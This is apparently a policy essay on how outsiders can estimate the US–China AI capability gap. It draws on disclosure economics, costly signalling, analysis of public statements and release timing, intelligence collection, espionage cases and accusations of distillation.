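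METR's work at Anthropic is newer evidence. METR saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. So Anthropic believes it knows things its competitors don't, and METR relied on some of them for its conclusions.

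Buck and Anders doubt that such secrets are very important. They note that open models are not far behind closed ones despite having less computing power and worse data, which would be odd if closed developers had far better methods. But they also concede that many open models probably learned from closed models' outputs, in which case similar ability can hide a larger gap in methods. This matters to export-control officials because a follower that depends on distilling the leader's models, unlike one with equally good methods, would fall behind if the leader stopped releasing them.

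Companies can also misjudge what their rivals know. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule for balancing a model's size against its training data before DeepMind published it in 2022. Buck had heard that OpenAI kept quiet about training models to reason step by step, while wrongly assuming that other companies already knew how. If a company with good contacts in San Francisco can misjudge its neighbours, an analyst on another continent can too.

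### When silence reveals bad news

Economists have a theory of what to conclude when someone withholds information they could disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that withholding information can fully reveal it. Suppose AI developers' unreleased models have quality scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, every developer wants to look strong, and any developer can prove its model's score at no cost.

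1. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume an average of 50.
2. Every developer with a score above 50 would do better to prove it, so they all do.
3. Outsiders now know that the silent ones score below 50 and assume an average of 25.
4. Every developer with a score above 25 then proves it, and so on.

In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from disclosing it, so outsiders assume that any developer that stays silent scored 0.

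Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this breaks down if some people are silent because they have nothing to disclose. A developer may have no new model, or may not have tested it yet. Developers with poor results can then stay silent and hope that outsiders take them for one of these. If u is the share of developers that would be silent whatever their score, the process stops at:

threshold = 100 × √u / (1 + √u)

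Developers disclose if their score is above the threshold and stay silent if it is below. The threshold is also the average score that outsiders should assume for a silent developer. It is 33 if a quarter of developers would stay silent whatever their score, and 0 if none would, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result.

Suppose a developer wants to look weaker than it is, perhaps to avoid new export controls or attention from regulators. It can prove that it has a strong model by letting people test it, but it can't prove that it doesn't have a stronger one. If it could, the argument would reverse and outsiders would treat silence as a sign of strength. Since they can't prove a low score, developers that want to look weak stay silent whatever their score, just like Dye's developers with nothing to disclose, and the same formula applies. If they make up half of all developers, outsiders should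 assume that a silent developer scores 41, not much below the average of 50.

The theory applies to some AI disclosures. A start-up that is selling shares and leaves a popular benchmark out of its launch post probably did badly on it, because it wants to look strong and could have run the test cheaply. The theory applies much less to unreleased models, since the same company may want investors to think it is ahead and regulators to think it is not. METR's statement about Anthropic's redactions is more informative than ordinary silence because it rules out the possibility that there was nothing to hide. But outsiders still can't tell whether the hidden evidence would make Anthropic look stronger or weaker, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

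### Flyorov and the missing papers

The best-known case of inferring secret research from a lack of publications is Georgy Flyorov's. In 1940 Flyorov and another Soviet physicist, Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret because the United States was trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The government restarted uranium research that September, though Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a bomb, and it is unclear how much Flyorov's letter mattered.

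Flyorov was right, and he had good evidence. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics in 1939, so the silence was a sharp change. All the leading researchers had stopped publishing on it at the same time, and they had no commercial reason to do so. But the same inference would have been premature in early 1941, because American physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, well before their government committed to building a bomb.

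Silence about AI is much weaker evidence because companies have many other reasons for it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if physicists were 90 percent likely to go silent when their government was building a bomb and 5 percent likely otherwise, their silence multiplied the odds of a bomb project by 18. If an AI company is 90 percent likely to be silent about its training methods when it has made a breakthrough and 80 percent likely when it hasn't, its silence raises the odds of a breakthrough by only an eighth.

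American AI publishing has also changed gradually, and only in part. Companies still publish many papers but withhold the valuable ones, and researchers who stop publishing have usually just changed jobs. It would be more informative if a company suddenly stopped publishing on one narrow subject, especially if it was also hiring in that field. Before o1, for example, OpenAI published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning and hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker-playing AI. Cloutier and colleagues see both as signs that the company was working on reasoning models, though they wrote this two years after o1 came out.

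## Weighing public statements and deliberate signals

Companies and politicians also describe the gap in public, usually because they want something. In September 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia was hoping to resume sales of its H20 chip in China. On 5 November Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then wrote later that day that it was nanoseconds behind in AI, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). By December he was calling Nvidia "generations ahead" of China in AI chips, Fortune (2025) reported, although China's chip industry had not fallen that much further behind since September.

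A statement like this is evidence about what the speaker wants as well as about the gap. To separate the two, an analyst can ask what the speaker would have said if the gap were twice as long or half as long. If the speaker would have said much the same thing, the statement provides almost no evidence of how long the gap is.

### Why talk is cheap

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept no less, so no division satisfies both. At least one of them is wrong, and they could find out by sharing what they know about their own forces. Fearon argued that they don't because each has a reason to misrepresent its private information. A state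 may exaggerate its strength to deter a rival or win concessions, or hide its strength so that the rival can't prepare for it.

Fearon then worked out what happens if one state can make an announcement before the other decides how much to demand. If a tough announcement reduced the demand, weak and strong states alike would make it. The listener therefore learns nothing and demands as much as it would have without the announcement. This result depends on the announcement requiring no sacrifice from the state that makes it. Fearon notes that such statements can be informative in some other kinds of bargaining, and that speakers who deal with each other repeatedly may protect a reputation for honesty.

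A costly signal avoids the problem if bluffing costs more than it gains:

cost to an honest speaker < gain from being believed < cost to a bluffer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a start-up would attract $50 million in investment if people believed its model matched the best American ones. Claiming this in a launch post costs nothing, so a company with a weak model would claim it too. Releasing the model's weights might cost any company $20 million in lost sales, and a company with a weak model another $60 million once testers exposed it, so only a company with a strong model would gain by releasing them.

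In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders sink costs when they pay upfront, such as by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a public commitment that their own citizens would punish them for breaking. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do.

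*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. It added instalment costs, which the sender continues to incur in the future (such as accounting for the chips in data centres), and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at once but may recover (such as investment in models that are easier to interpret). Most of CSET's examples concern intentions, such as whether a government will keep a promise to test its military AI. The US–China gap concerns ability, which a developer can demonstrate by letting people use its model. CSET also warns that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may assess costs differently from governments.

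### When to reveal a capability

A state that reveals a secret capability gives its rival a chance to counter it, but the capability can't impress a rival that doesn't know it exists. Green and Long studied this dilemma in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) through American efforts to track Soviet submarines. They concluded that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

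A state can also reveal what it can do while hiding how it does it, as Holmes (2020) pointed out in *Article Review 145*. AI companies do this whenever they publish a benchmark score without the training method. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, announcing its hacking ability while restricting access to the model. But the news that something is possible can alone help a rival. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but DeepSeek's R1 still matched some of its scores within months. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, however.

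Holmes also recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet ships carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull, so the American ships looked weaker even though they were better. American AI may similarly look weaker than it is because some of its strongest models are hidden inside companies.

### Who says what about the gap

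Four questions help in judging a statement:

1. Does it go against the speaker's interest?
2. Could outsiders check it?
3. What did it cost to make, or what would it cost if it were false?
4. Has the speaker acted as if it were true?

The table lists claims from November 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic's claims come from its essay *2028* (2026), which calls for tighter export controls, and from Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, quoted in Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). President Trump's remarks come from two IANS articles, *US Ahead of China in AI* (2026) and *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). The lawmakers' warning appears in Quaggin's *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026), and two former officials' remarks appear in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari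 Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). DeepSeek's claims come from its reports on V4 and on a smaller successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Speaker | Claim about the US lead | Likely interest | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2025: China "nanoseconds behind" | Selling chips to China; lighter regulation | Gap too small |
| DeepSeek, on V4 | April 2026: 3 to 6 months in reasoning | Impressing users; perhaps avoiding new controls | Gap too small, unless it wanted to look weak |
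| Anthropic | May 2026: "at least several months" | Tighter export controls | Either way |
| Brian Mast and Jim Banks, members of Congress | June 2026: China is eroding the lead | Support for a tougher China policy | Gap too small |
| Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | July 2026: six to nine months | Action against distillation; tighter controls | Either way |
| President Trump | July 2026: leading "substantially"; August: "way ahead" | Credit for his policies | Gap too large |
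| DeepSeek, on V4.1-Flash | September 2026: level on most benchmarks | Impressing users | Gap too small |
| Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser | October 2026: "six months or so" | Vindicating the controls of the Biden years | Gap slightly too large |
| Ylli Bajraktari, head of a think tank on US competitiveness | October 2026: increasingly "neck and neck" | Urgency about competing with China | Gap too small |

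Anthropic's case for tighter controls needs a gap long enough to show that the existing ones work but short enough to show that they don't work well enough, so its interest does not push its estimate in one direction. Its figures fit the eight months that CAISI had measured for DeepSeek V4, so they show little sign of distortion. Its claims about how distillation and policy affect the gap are more doubtful. Chhabra claimed that the lead would have been a year to 18 months without distillation, and the essay suggests that tighter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Nobody can test either claim, and the case for new policy depends on them much more than on the current gap. Anthropic does act as if distillation matters. Chhabra said it was shutting down millions of accounts a week for facilitating distillation. But a company would protect its product from copying even if copying had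 little effect on the national lead.

Huang had a great deal of money at stake. Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* that Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory in April 2025, after Washington began requiring licences for its chip sales to China, and that its Chinese market share had dropped from 95 to 50 percent since President Biden took office. Huang later put the share at zero, according to *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* in Tom's Hardware.

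Huang may still be right. He called Chinese models "excellent" in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), and independent tests of Kimi K3 that month largely support him. He was also contradicting OpenAI and Anthropic, both Nvidia customers, so the remark carried some risk for Nvidia. But Nvidia gains when anyone runs an open model on its chips.

Huang's most credible statement is about smuggling. In December 2026 he told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). This was against his interest, because it strengthened the case for stricter controls and came at a hearing where Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*,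 2026). His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) doesn't estimate the US–China gap, but we can't infer much from the omission because the hearing was mainly about smuggling.

Trump's claims are too vague to check, since "way ahead" could mean a lead of two months or two years. Within days of K3's release, he had threatened to block Chinese models, which suggests he was less confident than he sounded, though he may have had other reasons, such as the accusations of distillation.

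Sullivan's estimate is precise enough to compare with test results, and it falls in the middle of them, possibly because he took it from them. He has been out of office since January 2025, and a former official risks nothing by quoting a published range. Agreement between speakers can also mislead if they rely on the same source. Sullivan said that China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia. Five months earlier, Anthropic's essay cited an analysis in which Huawei would produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026. If both figures come from that analysis, an analyst should count them once. Bajraktari, on the same stage, said "neck and neck" but agreed that the United States was ahead on frontier models, so he and Sullivan may have had the same gap in mind.

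News outlets have interests as well. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. It also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who doubted that anybody truly knew what was going on, an admission from which an expert on the US–China competition has little to gain.

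### DeepSeek's admission

DeepSeek's statement about how far V4 trails the frontier is narrower than most accounts of it. It appears in a summary of reasoning results, where DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro was marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* said this suggested a path that "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". For agentic work, DeepSeek gave no figure in months and reported only that, in its own tests, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5. The Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless compared the three to six months with estimates of the whole US–China gap.

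The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* called the admission unusual for a model release. It was also less flattering than DeepSeek's own benchmark table. Although the admission goes against DeepSeek's interest, it may still understate the gap. CAISI's estimate was higher, and the newsletter ChinaTalk also thought the gap felt longer than DeepSeek admitted. The admission is more useful as a lower limit. If DeepSeek concedes at least three months, the true lag in reasoning is probably no shorter. That inference would fail if DeepSeek were trying to look weak, perhaps to avoid new export controls, but a company with that aim would be unlikely to advertise V4 as the best open model in the same report and give away the weights.

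Five months later DeepSeek was much less modest, writing that V4.1-Flash could match closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks and complete over 95 percent of real-world tasks. Anyone can check the first claim by downloading the model, but checking the second requires a list of the tasks. A developer's detailed findings are a better guide than a broader summary, and those in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* are weaker than its headline claims. DeepSeek claims parity with closed models on standard agentic tests, but in reasoning it compares the model with other open ones. It also concedes a gap on scientific agentic tasks and a distinct overall gap in work with images.

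### Reading messages into timing

Some observers also look for messages in when and how a Chinese company releases something. Defence analysts have reason to expect such messages, since the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, argues that China and Russia already choose which military capabilities to disclose. But a company can easily choose a release date, so even a deliberate choice reveals little about its ability.

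Coincidences are also common. Suppose an analyst is suspicious of any launch within two days of a summit, official visit or new export rule, and there are 15 such events a year. Those windows cover up to 75 days, so about one launch in five would look deliberate by chance.

Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro phone on sale on 29 August 2023, without a launch event, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Her department ran the US export controls. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process, which was more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. Chinese state media celebrated the phone as a defeat for the sanctions, and internet users made mock advertisements showing Raimondo as the phone's brand ambassador.

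The commercial explanation is that Huawei wanted to sell phones before Apple launched the iPhone 15 on 12 September. It had launched the previous Mate a day before the iPhone 14. Huawei linked the early sale to having shipped 100 million Mate phones. Washington announced Raimondo's trip only a week before the sale, by which time Huawei must already have made the phones. Huawei could therefore have moved the date to embarrass her, but not planned the product around her visit.

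The phone's processor mattered more than any message its release may have been meant to send. TechInsights had already found a simpler 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in 2022, so the phone mainly showed that SMIC could now make a complex one for a commercial product. It did not show how many SMIC could make or at what cost. Raimondo told Congress in September that her department had no evidence of production at scale.

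DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, in Beijing the same day. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Associated Press that the innovation was real but the timing was political, and compared the release with that of Huawei's phone. He argued that China wanted to make export controls look futile.

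DeepSeek also had ordinary reasons to release R1 then. It had shown a preview of its reasoning model exactly two months earlier and released V3, R1's base model, in late December. The Lunar New Year holiday was about to begin, and Moonshot released its own reasoning model on the same day as R1. Liang's meeting was one of the premier's regular consultations on the government's annual report. It shows that officials had noticed DeepSeek, but it isn't evidence that they chose the date. The release didn't overshadow the inauguration on the day, and stock markets didn't react until 27 January. The holiday seems the more likely explanation, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek chose the date for political effect.

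**Open release of strong models.** Bajraktari sees China's open-weight models as part of an old strategy of acquiring a technology, building it at home and selling it cheaply around the world. He cited 5G, drones and solar panels. President Xi has publicly called for openness in AI, which fits that reading.

The companies' behaviour fits a central plan less well, and Alibaba was not the only one to change course. ChinaTalk noted in April 2026 that Chinese developers had been moving away from open release, and in May Anthropic said they were keeping their best models proprietary. Shortly afterwards, Moonshot and Alibaba released their largest models openly. Companies following a central plan would probably have behaved more steadily than companies competing for users and short of chips.

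Whatever the motive, releasing weights is the most informative of these acts for a foreign analyst, because a company can't pass off a weak model as a strong one for long once others can run it. But a company may find it easier to give a model away after training a better one.

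## Collecting intelligence on a rival's AI development

Governments can learn about a rival's AI by reading papers and testing models, as outside researchers do, but they can also intercept messages and recruit people who work for the rival's companies. Even so, a better training method or a finished model on a server is almost invisible from outside, while buildings and power lines are easy to see.

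### What each kind of collection can show

| Kind of collection | Can show | Usually can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources (papers, job advertisements, company filings, news) | Research interests, staff, finances, released models | Whatever a company keeps secret |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling, power supply, pace of construction | Which chips are inside and what they are doing |
| Trade and procurement records | Planned purchases, suppliers, some deliveries | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad |
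| Intercepted communications | Plans, internal test results, technical problems | What staff discuss in person or encrypt well |
| Human sources | Unreleased models, failed projects, motives | What the source never sees |

Satellite images are most useful for estimating computing power. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so an analyst can count the cooling units on a data centre's roof and work out roughly how much power the building can use. Epoch AI does this for large American data centres, using commercial images and building permits. The next step is a division:

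number of chips ≈ power available for computing ÷ power per chip

Suppose a Chinese data centre has 100 megawatts for computing, and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. It could power about 71,000 chips. If they ran as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did during V3's training, they could do the computing estimated for V4 Pro's training in under five days.

The result is an upper limit, and the true figure may be far lower. The building may be half empty, or hold Chinese chips that do less work for the same power. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025, citing Chinese media, that as much as 80 percent of China's new AI computing capacity was idle. Photographs of China also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. And a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

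Research leaves even fewer traces. A company trying to match K3's gain in scaling efficiency with hardware alone would need about 2.5 times as many chips, and an analyst might notice the construction. Neither a better training method nor a finished model changes anything outside the building, since even V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fit on one large hard drive.

Procurement records can help reveal what is inside a data centre, but they record what buyers intended to install. In 2025 Bloomberg examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings, and found that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in western China. People familiar with American investigations told Bloomberg they thought China had about 25,000 such chips in total. Either the companies planned purchases they could not make, or American investigators had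 missed a great deal of smuggling.

Only intercepted messages and human sources are likely to reveal an unreleased model directly, and both need careful interpretation. An engineer who writes that a new model has beaten GPT-5.5 may mean it won on every test or only one, and may be trying to impress a manager. A human source can explain such a message, but recruiting one can take years, while a leading model may stay ahead for only a few months. Using human sources is also dangerous. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Journalists face some of the same reliability problems, though they can sometimes get information more easily, as they did about GLM-5.5's delay.

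### What American agencies have said

American intelligence agencies publish very little about the US–China AI gap. The main public document is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies. ODNI called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and said China aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It credited China with a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and growing foreign partnerships. It also said other powers' "robust progress" was challenging American advantages.

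ODNI did not estimate the size of the gap. Its most specific statement, the 2030 goal, closely follows a plan that the Chinese government published in 2017. The assessment also went out of date quickly. It used information available up to 14 March 2026, and the following month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and DeepSeek released V4.

In US intelligence assessments, the amount of attention given to AI has changed more than the wording. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared three years of these assessments. In 2024 the agencies wrote mostly about what AI might do for weapons, propaganda and surveillance. In 2025 they described a Chinese national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and in 2026 they gave AI a much larger place in the document. The comparison does not show whether the agencies thought China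 had gained ground.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, used the phrase "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S." when she presented the assessment to senators, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). She was introducing a point about the risks of using AI widely, whichever country leads, rather than forecasting that China would overtake the U.S.

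The agencies may have a much more precise classified estimate. ODNI offers policymakers further information in a classified setting, so the vagueness of the public version is poor evidence of what analysts know.

### Did the agencies miss DeepSeek?

Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had surprised them. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that there had been warning signs. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, the year it was founded. The profiles described its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and its 1,950-square-metre office. The research firm SemiAnalysis had also written about the company. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, was offering AI developers up to 250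 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs.

The author also gives two reasons for caution: the article benefits from hindsight, and secrecy keeps the public from knowing what the agencies knew. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. An agency could have issued a warning that senior officials ignored or never received.

Much of the article's evidence would have been hard to act on in advance. Many Chinese start-ups had ambitious founders and flattering press, and the size of an office doesn't indicate the quality of a model. DeepSeek's own releases were better evidence. Its V2 model started a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024, it showed a preview of its reasoning model that November, and it published the V3 report in December, weeks before R1. An agency could have followed all of this without spies if it had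 people who could understand a technical paper and had a reason to read it.

Part of the surprise also came from misreading DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure. If the agencies failed, they probably failed to notice and explain what was already public. More satellites or intercepts would not have fixed that.

There is some evidence that intelligence agencies underestimated China again. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an article based partly on conversations with officials, reported that China and Japan had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". Axios did not report what the agencies had anticipated, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were wrong by weeks or by a year.

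The Japanese example also weakens the claim. Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, switches between publicly available models, including American ones. A company can build a strong product this way without being close to training its own frontier model. Axios' Chinese example, GLM-5.2, is better evidence, though CAISI put it about six months behind.

Axios also quoted Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who thought it quite possible that the Chinese had very good models in private. Intelligence agencies are best placed to determine whether they do, but have not publicly said.

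### Instructions from the White House and Congress

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) includes an instruction to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, lists the Department of Energy, CAISI and the National Security Council among the bodies that should help assess such projects. Involving CAISI makes sense because its staff test Chinese models and could judge whether a secret report about one was plausible. But the plan is presidential policy, so a president can drop it without asking Congress.

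Congress has since passed a law with related requirements. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contains that year's Intelligence Authorization Act, which requires:

- a strategy, within 60 days, for coordinating foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies and sharing it with other departments, including those that run export controls
- one official, within 180 days, to manage all intelligence collection on China, in a post that lapses at the end of 2030
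- guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) on protecting AI from theft by foreign states
- the removal of DeepSeek's application from intelligence systems, with exceptions for research and national security

None of these provisions requires an estimate of how advanced Chinese AI is, but the same law gives the agencies a year to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint judgement, on China's progress in biotechnology. They must also count the staff who work on biotechnology threats and plan how to recruit more experts. The Director of National Intelligence may extend the estimate to related sectors, which could include AI, and can order a separate AI estimate at any time. A secret AI estimate may already exist.

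The proposals for 2027 are still bills. The House Intelligence Committee passed its version on 20 July 2026. It would require the agencies to tell Congress how much money and how many people they devote to open-source intelligence, and would direct how they buy commercial satellite images. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes that the House also proposed major open-source reforms the year before, but they were left out of the final act. This is discouraging, given how much of the evidence about DeepSeek was public.

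The Senate's version has more provisions on AI companies. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill would set up a three-year trial in which the NSA shares intelligence about threats with frontier developers. It would also send intelligence staff to work temporarily at technology companies. Another section would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed it. This section comes closest to requiring an assessment of the US–China gap, because the risk of selling a chip depends partly on what the buyer could already do without it.

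### Spying on American laboratories

Chinese intelligence has reason to target American companies, because they hold the country's most valuable AI models and methods. On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not doing enough to protect them. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from it.

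Their argument about motive is strong, because stolen research would save China time and money, but a motive is not evidence that China has succeeded in stealing any. Speakers at a House hearing the month before had given similar warnings, and Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported that some participants cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

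Court cases give firmer evidence, though of narrower thefts. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In 2022 Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from the company's self-driving car project before leaving for a Chinese car maker.

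Neither man stole the weights of a frontier model. Ding's files could have helped a company build better computing systems, but the company would still have needed chips, data and a training method. Prosecutions are also a poor measure of the amount of spying, because they include only people whom investigators caught and could charge in open court.

Hackers can get information without recruiting anyone. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models, but a rival could have learned from researchers' conversations which ideas were working.

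Public Chinese statements reveal little about what China's spies have learned. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's state security minister named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in a September warning about hacking. However, the minister could have got both names from the news.

### Distillation

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. A developer can do this without a break-in by opening many accounts, often through intermediaries that hide its location, and collecting the answers to a large number of questions.

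In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned in September of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation.

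In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and had obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Those companies could explain why they had chosen Chinese models but not how the models had been trained, so the committees relied on federal investigations and consultations with American AI developers for information about training. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists classified briefings among the committees' sources.

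The Chinese government has called the accusations groundless. DeepSeek's denial in *Nature* was more specific but covered only part of its training. State media have attacked the accusers' motives. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cites a Wired investigation into a group that was spreading fears about Chinese AI and had links to a political fund backed by an OpenAI co-founder. These findings are a good reason to check American claims carefully, but they don't show whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

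Independent critics mostly question how much distillation helped. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek was too small to matter much. A rough calculation supports this. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, DeepSeek collected 1.5 billion tokens, or about one for every 22,000 in V4 Pro's training data. This ratio understates their value, because well-chosen answers are far more useful for training than ordinary web text. By the same calculation, MiniMax collected 130 billion tokens, which is harder to dismiss.

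Outsiders can't check the numbers, because only Anthropic has the account records. The agencies' warning may independently support the numbers, or the agencies and the House committees may have relied on Anthropic's records.

### How distillation complicates an estimate

A test of a distilled model may reveal more about what its developer can copy than about what the developer can create on its own. Suppose a Chinese company needs two months to collect a new American model's answers and four months to train and release its own model. It could stay about six months behind the American public frontier whether its own research was six or 18 months behind, and it would get the same scores on CAISI's tests in either case.

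Whether China developed an AI ability itself or copied it hardly matters to a military, because a copied hacking ability works as well as an original one. It matters a great deal for a forecast, though. If American companies stopped the copying, the lag would stay near six months if China had been developing its abilities itself, but would grow towards 18 months if it had been relying on copying.

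Some evidence can help distinguish a developer's own research from copying. A model that beats every model it could have copied, as K3 did in front-end coding, probably owes something to its developer's own work. Detailed accounts of reinforcement learning and failed training runs also suggest real research. The best test would be to see how the developer progresses after American companies block access to their models, though the new chip rule will make the result harder to interpret.

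The House committees also claimed that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, particularly hacking. They cited an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. That lag is only slightly under six months, and it is nearly seven if counted from February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in hacking was also six to seven months. The committees may have stronger evidence in their classified annex, but their published evidence supports the claim that the gap is short, not that it has suddenly collapsed.

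### Staff, secrecy and counter-measures

Few people can judge whether an intercepted training plan is a breakthrough or a routine experiment, and AI companies pay most of them far more than a government can. Agencies could ask those companies for help, but according to an article in The Cipher Brief, intelligence staff must go through a lot of bureaucracy before contacting American industry. The Senate's proposed fellowships would help a little, but the knowledge of an employee who returned after a year at a company would soon be out of date.

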